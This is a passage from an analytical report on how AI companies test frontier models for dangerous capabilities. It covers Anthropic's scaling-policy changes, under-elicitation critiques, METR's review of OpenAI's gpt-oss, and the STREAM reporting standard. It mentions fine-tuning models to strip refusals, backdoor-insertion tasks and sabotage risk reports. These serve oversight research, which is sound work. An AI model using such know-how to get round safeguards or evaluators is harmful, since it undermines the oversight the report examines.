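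One of the more specific complaints, from commenters on the forum LessWrong, was that Anthropic no longer defined its evaluations in the policy. A high score is hard to dismiss when the developer chose the test and the pass mark before seeing the model's results. If it chooses them during the assessment, it can decide that the test was too easy or measured the wrong skill, or that the model still lacks some other necessary ability. Any of these may be true, but a company that wants to release the model will look harder for reasons to dismiss a high score than for reasons to distrust a low one.

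Commenters also objected that Anthropic had turned a threshold into a checkpoint. Version 1.0 required ASL-3 safeguards for a model that showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. Version 2.0 replaced this with a checkpoint for models that can do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. A model that reaches the checkpoint gets more tests. Anthropic aims to have met the ASL-3 security standard by then, or to be close to meeting it, but this is not a binding requirement.

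Anthropic explained this change by saying that it had picked the original level mainly to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and that it now believed models at that level did not need ASL-3 safeguards. This is plausible, since one of the five original tasks was only to add a feature to a web framework. Anthropic also added a threshold for AI research and gave part of it a number. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024: 4.2-fold from more computation, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and threefold from improvements after training. A model would cross the threshold if it caused two years of such growth in one, roughly a thousandfold increase. Version 2.0 therefore put a number on the danger level even though it dropped the numerical buffer.

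### The case for flexible wording

Anthropic's case for the 2024 changes starts from the time good elicitation takes. Building a scaffold, fine-tuning a model and reading failed transcripts can take weeks. With a full round due every three months, teams had to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones and had little time to improve their methods. A rushed test tends to understate what a model can do, so a strict timetable can produce a false rule-out, which is the mistake it is meant to prevent. Testing every six months may well be better if the extra time makes the tests more thorough.

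Version 2.0 also kept some protection between full rounds of testing. Anthropic promised routine preliminary assessments, including automated tests to detect a fourfold increase in effective compute, and reserved full testing for notably more capable models. Combining quick checks with occasional thorough ones is a sensible use of researchers' limited time.

Fixed tests also become outdated. One of the five tasks in version 1.0 was to put a backdoor in MPT-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2023, and another depended on the details of Anthropic's API. Once a developer publishes a task, solutions can end up in the training data, and the score then partly measures memory. Anthropic had planned to replace any task its models had memorised. A policy that ties a company to an old test can reduce safety, because the test may miss a danger nobody had thought of, or may flag a harmless model and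 lead staff to ignore alarms.

If nobody can tell a threefold buffer from an eightfold one, "sixfold" gives readers a false sense of precision. A company could claim to comply on the basis of a rough extrapolation, and outsiders could check that no better than they could check a written argument. With a written argument, the company at least has to set out its assumptions, so a reviewer can challenge each one. Under version 2.0, a failed argument also counted against the company.

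These are good reasons to change tests often and give up the sixfold figure, but weaker reasons to leave the pass mark open. A developer can design new tests for every model and still write down, before running them, which results would count as crossing the threshold. It can also publish its forecasts so that others can compare them with what happened. If Anthropic had predicted a 10-point gain from six months of better elicitation and the actual gain had been 30 points, the difference would have helped Anthropic and others judge how large the next margin should be.

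In Version 2.0, Anthropic promised to publish, where possible, descriptions of the results that would indicate a model was no longer safe to store under its ASL-2 standard. It also kept a list of specific weapons-related abilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards. It considered this list sensitive and planned to share it with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Some criteria may therefore have existed before the tests, but most outsiders could not see them. Publishing a list of the most worrying biological skills could help an attacker, but that is a much weaker reason for secrecy about tests of AI research.

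### The dispute over version 3

Before version 3.0, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Its main argument for the change is that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It therefore now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It commits to delay a highly capable model only when it has a clear lead, or when its competitors can all make strong safety arguments and it has not yet matched them.

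This argument concerns safeguards and pauses, and by itself it gives no reason to drop a standard for elicitation. A company can test a model thoroughly without stopping work on it. If Anthropic may go ahead despite a high risk, readers have more reason to want that risk measured accurately.

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, was a prominent advocate of the rewrite. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky believes the strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake and prefers ambitious public goals. Version 3.0 contains such goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic can change the roadmap but promises to grade itself openly against it.

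One argument for this approach is that a softer commitment might produce more honest measurement. If a finding that a model has crossed a threshold would halt the company, everyone involved has a strong reason not to make that finding. They can avoid it without lying, by asking for one more test or interpreting an unclear result generously. If the finding leads only to a published report and a closer look at safeguards, it is easier for them to be candid.

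This seems right about the incentive, but version 3.0 removes only some of the pressure. If Anthropic finds that a model is "highly capable", it may still have to delay the model and, if the public Risk Report omits important information, get an outside review. The risk of embarrassment and lost sales also remains. A more direct remedy would be to let someone other than the chief executive make the finding. In a second post on version 3, Mowshowitz cites a commenter called aysja, who replied that if Anthropic does not trust itself to measure accurately the abilities that might trigger a pause, this is further evidence that voluntary self-governance isn't working.

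The research institute GovAI was more sympathetic in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It thought a company should be honest about its constraints rather than retain commitments it would not follow in practice. It also noted that the new system still depends largely on Anthropic reporting on itself. Outsiders know better what to expect from a company with a candid policy, but they still have to rely on its account of its own models.

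Mowshowitz accepts part of this, and thanked Anthropic for announcing in advance that it would not keep its promises. But he argues in his first post that people had relied on those promises, and that breaking them makes future agreements between developers and governments harder. In his second, he calls version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He thinks the policy depends on trusting Anthropic, because the company can change the text at any time and whether an argument is "strong" is a matter of judgment. He expects Anthropic mostly to do what it believes is right, but sees little in the document that would stop it if its beliefs were wrong.

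His objection is more relevant to elicitation than the competition argument. A company can sincerely want to be safe and still under-elicit its models, as Anthropic's experience in 2024 showed. Requiring staff to try certain techniques protects against honest mistakes as well as bad motives. Anthropic's researchers may still follow the elicitation standard from version 2.2, or a better one, but the policy no longer requires them to.

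### Permission to downgrade and proof of downgrading

Critics often conflate the claim that the policy's wording permits discretionary downgrading with the claim that Anthropic has done it. The policy's text is enough to establish only the first. Version 1.0 already permitted some downgrading, but Anthropic had to pause training and change a public document to do it. Under version 2.0, Anthropic had to satisfy itself that a model was below the threshold, using criteria it mostly did not publish. Under version 3.0, it can keep a model classified as below the AI research threshold by not determining that the model is above it.

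The second claim needs evidence about a particular model. A critic would have to identify a result that could reasonably count as a crossing, show that Anthropic judged it below the threshold, and show that Anthropic had not settled the criteria beforehand. The last step is the hardest because outsiders cannot tell unpublished criteria from criteria that never existed. Vague wording makes downgrading easier to do and harder to detect, so the lack of a proven case is only weak evidence that it has not happened.

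The clearest early test of version 2 came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic had not concluded that the model had reached the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but it applied the protections as a precaution because it could not rule that out. This suggests that Anthropic was not set on using every ambiguity in its favour.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that this judgment, which drew partly on a staff survey, was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy came into force without that threshold. To anyone who suspects downgrading, Anthropic will appear to have removed the threshold just as its models were approaching it.

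The timing of that decision is suspicious, but it spared Anthropic little work. Under version 2.2, crossing the threshold would have required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case about the risk of misaligned goals. Anthropic had already published a sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 that covered much of the same material. Version 3.0 also adds a threshold for sabotage, which applies once widely used models could plausibly carry it out. That threshold is easier to meet than one based on the ability to replace a researcher.

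Anthropic has revised the remaining threshold for AI research twice since then. Under version 3.4, a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been but the overall pace stays constant or slows. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize". A public revision like this can have the same effect as downgrading a result if a model that would have met the old definition does not meet the new one. The difference is that anyone can compare the two texts and object.

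Discretion can also lead to more caution than the rules require. In version 3.1, Anthropic made explicit that it could pause development or deployment even when the policy did not require it. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Version 3.4 sets no test score at which Anthropic must stop such releases or may resume them.

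## AI Lab Watch's reading of the companies' test reports

Outsiders who suspect a company of explaining away a worrying test result have to start with the reports it publishes with its models. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch read these reports closely in 2024 and 2025, and argued that companies drew too little ability out of their models and did not explain why their results meant a model was safe. The complaint about missing explanations has held up better, because anyone can check it against the reports, and other researchers later did. His evidence of weak elicitation is a few striking scores, all from models dating from 2025 or earlier, and some of them mean less than they first seem to.

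### The scorecard and the comparison of testing practices

In his 2024 comparison of developers' testing, Stein-Perlman put Google DeepMind first, OpenAI level with Anthropic or slightly ahead, Meta far behind, and everyone else behind Meta. He endorsed this ranking only weakly. He left out the quality of the tests because he had not worked out which ones were good, and he thought their quality might matter more than anything the comparison covered. He thought weak elicitation was sometimes fine if the safety buffer was large enough, but that developers basically had to use fine-tuning, step-by-step reasoning and basic tools because these can add so much.

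In May 2025, Stein-Perlman replaced an older scorecard with one he had redone from scratch, and announced it in AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard*. It covered seven companies. For sharing information about risks, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 32%, xAI 28%, Google DeepMind 13%, and Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek 0%. For planning, Google DeepMind scored highest with 26%, and four companies got 0%. No company got more than 14% for its preparations against catastrophic misuse.

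In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information, though he thought the numbers were much better than nothing. One reader asked him what a score of 50% or 37% was supposed to mean. The question is fair, because a percentage for a whole company is little help in judging whether a particular model was safe.

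Stein-Perlman's readings of individual reports are more useful for that. He put them on a second website, AI Safety Claims Analysis, and summarised them in June 2025 in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. As far as he knew, hardly anyone else was analysing companies' tests for dangerous abilities. In September 2025, he stopped maintaining the AI Lab Watch site, saying he might return or hand it to someone else. The scorecard therefore does not cover the models companies have released since.

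### Two testers, one model

RE-Bench is METR's set of seven tasks in AI research engineering. A score of 0 matches the solution the model starts from, and 1 matches a human expert's solution. In the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic reported an average score of 0.2386 on four of the tasks. According to AI Lab Watch, the previous model, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (nicknamed Sonnet 3.6), scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it and 0.51 when METR did. The difference of 0.30 between the testers is about ten times the difference of 0.03 between the models in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic described the improvement between models as "within the noise".

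But Anthropic had modified the tasks, and it warned in the system card that "internal infrastructural differences" made its scores not directly comparable with METR's. It hoped to reduce these differences in a future release. Stein-Perlman suspected that weaker elicitation was the main cause of the gap in scores. In a companion post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, he conceded that METR's way of reporting results seemed complicated and that he hadn't investigated it. If METR had counted the best of several runs, for instance, the scoring would explain part of the gap. He also noted that Anthropic had run one of the tasks only four times, even though the results varied a lot between runs.

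He had a stronger case that Anthropic should have mentioned METR's score and discussed the difference. But a score of 0.51 is only about halfway from the starting solution to the expert's, so it would not by itself have overturned Anthropic's conclusion that the model was below its threshold for AI research.

That conclusion depended more on whether the model could do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. In one such test, the model had to write a program that removes near-duplicate entries from a file. Anthropic had set the pass mark at success in 20% of runs, and the model succeeded in 4 out of 30, or 13%. Anthropic called this "below our threshold but close to it". A model with a true success rate of 20% would succeed in four or fewer of 30 runs about a quarter of the time, so the model may have missed the mark by chance. A small improvement in elicitation could have changed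 this result, whereas on RE-Bench even METR's much higher score would not have reached the expert's level.

Later models perform far better. Claude Opus 4.6 averages 97% in METR's run logs, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* compiles. The logs record each run as a pass or a fail, so this figure is not comparable with 0.24 or 0.51.

### From 5% to 100% on Meta's hacking tests

Meta's CyberSecEval 2 offers a cleaner comparison, because the researchers who got the higher scores also reran Meta's method. In one class of tests, a program contains a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets an overly long input overwrite neighbouring memory. The model must find an input that exploits the flaw to make the program print a score it could not normally reach. Meta gave the model the program's full source code and required it to reply with only an answer in a fixed format, with no room to reason.

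Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, built a system called Naptime that let models work more like a human researcher. The model could reason at length, look up parts of the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger, for up to 16 steps per attempt. The system then checked automatically whether the answer worked. Their scores on the buffer overflow tests were:

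| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

GPT-4 Turbo made the well-known jump from 5% in Meta's paper to 100% within ten attempts using Naptime. Most of the gain came from the reasoning and tools rather than the extra attempts, since 20 attempts with Meta's prompt reached only 20%. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from the same tools. Glazunov and Brand suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability to use such a complex environment well.

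Even Naptime did not elicit the models' full ability. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling the model to find and exploit a vulnerability, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72. Another of their scores was initially too high. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 on a second class of tests, but some of the problems had an unintended easy solution, and the score fell to 0.55 once the researchers removed it.

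Stein-Perlman used this case to argue that Meta had no basis for concluding that its own models were far from dangerous. However, GPT-4 Turbo is OpenAI's model, and Glazunov and Brand published no results for any of Meta's. With Naptime, a Meta model might have gained as much as GPT-4 Turbo or as little as GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the results refute Meta's claim that language models in general "have a ways to go before performing well on this benchmark". Meta also wrote that language models were unlikely to disrupt hacking in their current state. That may well have been right, since Glazunov and Brand themselves thought such tools needed substantial progress before they would matter to working security researchers.

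Meta came closest to replying in its next round of tests, CyberSecEval 3. According to *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Meta listed the lack of step-by-step reasoning and tools as a limitation, then used the same method again.

### One attempt or several

According to AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. If the score were a simple success rate, which it may not be, eight independent attempts at 15% each would be enough to account for the increase, because at least one would succeed 73% of the time.

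Here the company seems to have changed only how it counted. The higher figure is probably the better guide to danger in AI research, where an engineer can run eight versions of a program and keep the fastest. But eight tries cost eight times as much as one, so neither figure is simply the true one.

Stein-Perlman criticized OpenAI and Anthropic for giving their models only one attempt on such tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software problems, Anthropic used the 42 hardest problems and set the pass mark at 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved an average of 9.65 of them, or 23%. Under the pass@10 rule that Anthropic had planned to use in 2023, the same model could have scored anywhere from 23% to 93%, depending on whether it always solved the same problems or had an equal chance on each. Anthropic averaged its result over 20 attempts, so it had the data to calculate the pass@10 score.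 Stein-Perlman said that someone at Anthropic whom he considered reasonable disagreed with him about single attempts, and that he could not yet explain that person's case properly.

Anthropic allowed more attempts on some other tests in the same system card, including between 5 and 30 on its hacking challenges. In the biological tests, it generated several answers and picked the best, used a version of the model without safeguards when one was available, and revised its prompts after studying the failures.

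### What would have changed the conclusion

Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that a company would report strong scores and conclude that the model was not dangerous without explaining how it got from the scores to that conclusion.

OpenAI's April 2025 report on o3 is his clearest case. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which would have crossed its High threshold. According to AI Lab Watch, OpenAI gave results for four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI described one as close to saturation, the point where a test can no longer tell strong models apart. On the other three, o3 matched or beat human experts. A model can do that and still be below the threshold, but these tests could not show that o3 was below it, and OpenAI did not say what evidence did.

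*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out that the format of one test also hid some of o3's progress. On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, OpenAI asked models to pick the one correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later ran a harder version in which models had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI could hardly have known to use the harder version, since SecureBio published its recommended method after the o3 report came out.

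Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave results for six multiple-choice tests in biology and chemistry and compared them only with those of older Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, although the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test. Google DeepMind ruled out danger on the grounds that the model did not "consistently or completely" help with the key bottlenecks in making a weapon. That may be a good reason, but readers cannot check it because it came from open-ended testing whose details the company did not publish.

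Anthropic published more of its thresholds, so its reasoning is easier to criticise. One of its biological tests was a set of four tasks from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of laboratory skills. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card, Anthropic called this test saturated and said it was no longer "a valid rule-out evaluation". According to AI Lab Watch, Anthropic did not mention this in its Claude 4 report and wrote only that the models were below the threshold.

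It is sensible to retire a test that has become too easy, but if Anthropic then used the same test as evidence that the next model was safe, that looks a lot like discretionary downgrading. Anthropic may have had an unpublished reason, and the change made no difference for Claude Opus 4, which got the stronger ASL-3 protections anyway. It could have mattered for Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic cleared without them.

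Stein-Perlman also called two of Anthropic's biological pass marks "absurd". One was for a trial in which people tried to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, with or without the model's help. In the Claude 3.7 version, participants averaged 24% to 27% without the model and 50% to 57% with it, or about 2.1 times as high. Anthropic considered the risk acceptable up to 2.8 times and significantly higher from 5 times. But if people score 24% unaided, a perfect score is only about 4.2 times as high, so no model could have reached the upper mark. A second mark, an average of 80% with the model's help, was possible to reach, but because it was an average, it did not reflect the one Anthropic employee who scored 91%.

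One reader of *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argued that high scores on tests of this kind may overstate how useful a model is in practice, because the tests don't require it to remember things over a long project or learn as it goes. The argument has some force for a plan that takes months of laboratory work. But the reader could not see how it would explain why Opus 4 is possibly dangerous and Sonnet 4 is safe.

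The Claude 3.7 results also show why separate pass marks aren't enough. The model beat the human baseline in virology and saturated LAB-Bench. It scored 69.7% on a test of the steps for acquiring a virus, where Anthropic would rule danger out below 50% and rule it in above 80%. It answered 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons better than experts, short of the pass mark of 27. Anthropic concluded that the model was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, but did not say what combination of results would have changed its conclusion. METR later pressed OpenAI for such criteria when it reviewed the company's tests on its open-weight model gpt-oss.

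### Chosen examples and private evidence

Stein-Perlman called his few examples of bad elicitation "cherry-picked", but concluded from them that models' reported abilities were "substantially—sometimes massively—weaker than their true capabilities". The examples show that this can happen, but not how often. He had some excuse for relying on them, because companies kept most of their elicitation hidden and he thought a systematic analysis was impossible from public information. Relying on public documents had misled him once before, about the wording of Anthropic's replication threshold.

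Stein-Perlman also could not see what the companies knew privately. He criticised Google DeepMind for not saying how many attempts Gemini 2.5 Pro got on its hacking tests, but added that he had heard it was at least ten. Anthropic withheld some of its biological results and pass marks as too sensitive to publish, and said it shared its complete assessment with outside testing partners. But his complaint was about the published reports, which he said did not justify the companies' conclusions.

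By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all started saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous abilities in biology, as Stein-Perlman noted in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. This fits his view that the companies had ruled out such abilities on thin evidence. It does not prove the earlier conclusions wrong, because the newer models were also more capable. The change shifted the argument in biology from whether a model is dangerous to whether its safeguards work.

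### How STREAM grades a report

A few months after the critique, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) published *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which lists 28 criteria for a good report on chemical and biological benchmarks. The group included staff of METR, SecureBio and GovAI, and consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report gets one point for each criterion it meets, half a point if it meets only a stated minimum, and none otherwise.

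For elicitation, the minimum is to report, for each test, how the testers prompted the model, how they sampled its answers, and what tools or scaffolding it had. Full credit requires enough detail for an outsider to judge the effort, including how the testers developed their prompts, any data they used for fine-tuning, and the limits on time and computation. Separate criteria cover which version of the model the company tested and which safeguards were active. If some details are too sensitive to publish, the company can show them to an independent body, which then vouches for them in the report.

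Other criteria deal with Stein-Perlman's complaint about reasoning. The report must state what evidence would have changed its conclusion. To get full credit, it must also say whether the company registered this beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. It should forecast how much the model might improve with better elicitation over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months if the developer releases the weights. Readers could compare this forecast with the company's elicitation margin.

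Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one test and 8 of 22 on another. On the same count, the Opus 4 report reached at most 11 of 23 on any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. None of the three reports fully described its elicitation, included an example question, or gave concrete conditions under which its conclusion would have been different.

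These grades support Stein-Perlman's complaint about missing explanations, though they are not quite independent of him. All three graders helped write STREAM, and STREAM thanks him for feedback. But the graders sent their judgments to the companies' safety teams, invited objections and considered them before settling the grades. They were also milder in tone than he was. They accepted that a company may have good reasons to weigh its evidence as a whole, and asked only that it publish in advance some examples of results that would raise its estimate of the risk.

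STREAM measures only how well a company reports its tests, so an excellent test can score zero and a badly designed one can get full marks if the report describes it honestly. A high grade therefore would not show that a model was safe, or even that the company had elicited its capabilities well.

### Disclosure since spring 2025

The grades cover only reports from spring 2025, and Reed and colleagues already had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. Google's 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon has several sections on elicitation, while Stein-Perlman found almost nothing on the subject in the Gemini 2.5 Pro report's discussion of hacking tests. Anthropic also admitted in a system card that it had under-elicited Claude Opus 4.6 in one test.

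Outsiders now also publish more of their own results. SecureBio has released reports on its pre-release tests independently of the developers, including one on GPT-5.5. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* appears alongside a list of METR's evaluations, including those of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Readers can compare these results with the company's, much as they could with METR's score for RE-Bench.

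Such comparisons still have the problem that Anthropic raised about RE-Bench. More than two dozen programs for running tests are in use, and they do not all calculate scores the same way, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. IBM, Hugging Face and others are trying to fix this with a common reporting format and a shared database, which lists more than 22,000 results.

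Models are also mastering tests faster. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". More companies may therefore have to decide, as Anthropic did with LAB-Bench, what a test still shows once a model has nearly mastered it.

The limit on how many tokens (pieces of text) a model can use may now be the most important detail in a report on hacking tests. The UK's AI Security Institute set such a limit in its tests. By May 2026, it found that lifting the limit would raise success rates so much that it could no longer reliably estimate the length of tasks the models could handle, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Under STREAM, companies should report such limits in full, but its first version covers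 only chemistry and biology, so a company can leave them out of its hacking results without losing a point.

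## METR's review of OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss

STREAM grades reports after publication, when it is usually too late to improve the tests. In 2025, METR and two other outside reviewers commented on OpenAI's gpt-oss tests while the company could still change them. OpenAI accepted most of METR's advice on elicitation but would not disclose what result would have counted as dangerous.

### Why open weights need a wider margin

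On August 5, 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, for anyone to download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that if an attacker retrains such a model to cause harm, OpenAI cannot add safeguards or revoke access.

If a developer underestimates a model that runs on its own servers, it can still filter requests, ban users or withdraw the model, so the elicitation margin only has to last until the next round of tests. Once the weights are public, the developer can't undo a mistake that later tests reveal. The margin therefore has to cover every elicitation method that people invent for as long as the model is worth using.

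Refusals add almost nothing to this margin. The released version of gpt-oss-120b scored zero on one set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, but it beat the human experts after OpenAI retrained it.

### OpenAI's worst-case estimate

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI estimated the danger of gpt-oss-120b by modifying it as an attacker might. The researchers trained the model to stop refusing, then made separate versions that were as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They left out AI self-improvement because the model was not close to the threshold for that risk and they doubted that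 fine-tuning would change this.

AI Lab Watch had objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that tests give a lower bound on a model's ability, when their purpose is to find an upper bound. With gpt-oss, OpenAI got closer to an upper bound than most developers do, because it used its own best training methods, which few attackers could match.

The researchers compared the retrained model with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the High threshold, and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On four tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. On every hacking test, o3 matched or beat it, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks unaided. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group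 concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area, even with this training.

The biology results leave little room for error. OpenAI's report on o3 described its models as "on the cusp" of High, and by the time of the gpt-oss study the company was treating a newer product, ChatGPT agent, as High. If the retrained gpt-oss was about as capable as o3, a fairly small improvement in elicitation could have taken it over the threshold. Wallace and colleagues list possible shortcomings in their elicitation, including limited training data and simple scaffolding, but do not estimate how much capability better methods would add overall.

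They examined this question more closely for hacking, where none of the other elicitation methods they tried added more than four percentage points. They also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one who had to go unnoticed on a live system probably could not. Many of the model's failures came from poor time management, trouble with tools and giving up too early. Better scaffolding might fix some of these.

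OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models to assess whether releasing it would make the world more dangerous. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored close to gpt-oss. On a new test, TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss was clearly better than all three other models. OpenAI had not retrained those models, so the comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's lead. The researchers concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not substantially advance the frontier.

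This second comparison cannot show that a model is safe. If ten releases in a row each beat the best open model by three points, they raise the frontier by 30 points, though no single release adds more than three. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say developers should also consider absolute risk. The baseline moved during their study, because OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's model and added the other two when they came out.

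### METR's 17 recommendations

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. According to METR, recommendations for better elicitation or additional tests were in scope if they were relevant to catastrophic risk and OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. These limits would have excluded most slow studies, such as a laboratory trial with novices.

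METR received an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, another OpenAI model on which the company had first tried the method. The reviewers also had a one-hour Q&A with the researchers. METR did not assess gpt-oss's abilities as a whole or whether OpenAI should release the weights. In the model card, OpenAI says it engaged the reviewers to "independently review and validate" its method, which is more than METR describes doing.

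METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. By its account, OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR then read the published study and counted eight as implemented:

| Subject | Urgent recommendations implemented | All recommendations implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Mitigations | None made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |

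The model card gives only combined totals for the three reviewers. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 urgent ones. The three urgent recommendations the card lists as rejected don't match any of METR's six, so OpenAI apparently counted all of METR's urgent requests as met. METR thought one of them, a request for clear criteria for High capability, had been only partly met.

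In response to METR's urgent advice on elicitation, OpenAI trained the model on material closer to an important biology test, showed how extra computation affected the scores, stated what resources it assumed an attacker had, and separated refusals from genuine failures. Judging by METR's count, OpenAI largely kept its framework's promise of thorough elicitation for gpt-oss.

METR notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider anyone with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. This still leaves a gap, because a biology start-up, for example, could do major retraining for legitimate reasons and publish the improved weights, and an attacker with little money could then start from those. This seems quite likely with a popular open model, since people already publish versions of open models with the refusals removed.

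### ProtocolQA and the missing criteria

Several of METR's recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols. In OpenAI's version, the model reads a protocol containing a serious error, learns how the experiment turned out, and has to explain how to fix the procedure. OpenAI had 19 scientists with doctorates answer the test's 108 questions for comparison. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all of the four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so METR thought this test might decide whether a model counted as High.

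METR asked for extra checks on the test. An earlier version had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI fixed it and reran every model. OpenAI also added TroubleshootingBench, which uses protocols that scientists had followed in their own labs and that aren't available online. The retrained gpt-oss scored below the expert mark on both tests, as did o3.

METR also wanted OpenAI to state clear criteria for classifying a model as High, and to justify both the criteria and the use of ProtocolQA. OpenAI said it included ProtocolQA because, unlike the other tests, it could measure an ability to detect errors. But OpenAI did not publish the criteria, such as which expert baselines a model would have to exceed.

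Without them, readers can draw opposite conclusions from the same results. In the model card, OpenAI reports five biology tests and gives two human baselines for some of them. On a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge (practical know-how that scientists rarely write down), every model beat the 80th-percentile expert score of 63%, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. On ProtocolQA, the model card calls 54% the consensus baseline, while Wallace and colleagues call it the 80th percentile.

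The retrained gpt-oss beat the human baseline on three of the five tests, if the lower baseline is used for the tacit knowledge test. Both gpt-oss and o3 would then rate as High under a rule that a model must beat people on most of the tests, but not under a rule that it must beat them on all five. OpenAI's conclusion fits the second rule but not the first, and the company has not said whether it used either.

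When METR asked, OpenAI said it decides through "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". The published study uses these words about the overall risk of releasing gpt-oss, where safeguards are clearly relevant. They fit less well as a description of how OpenAI measures capability. Under its framework, a finding of High capability makes certain safeguards compulsory, so having safeguards should not count against that finding.

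METR raised the matter again after the study came out. OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High capability in biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. METR hoped OpenAI would let outsiders scrutinize them in future.

### Holistic judgment and disclosure in advance

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a threshold finding draws on test results and also "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", such as how sound the tests were. But OpenAI also lists the Safety Advisory Group's options. If the automated test results stay below their indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model is below High. Otherwise, it can treat the model as High or ask for a deeper study.

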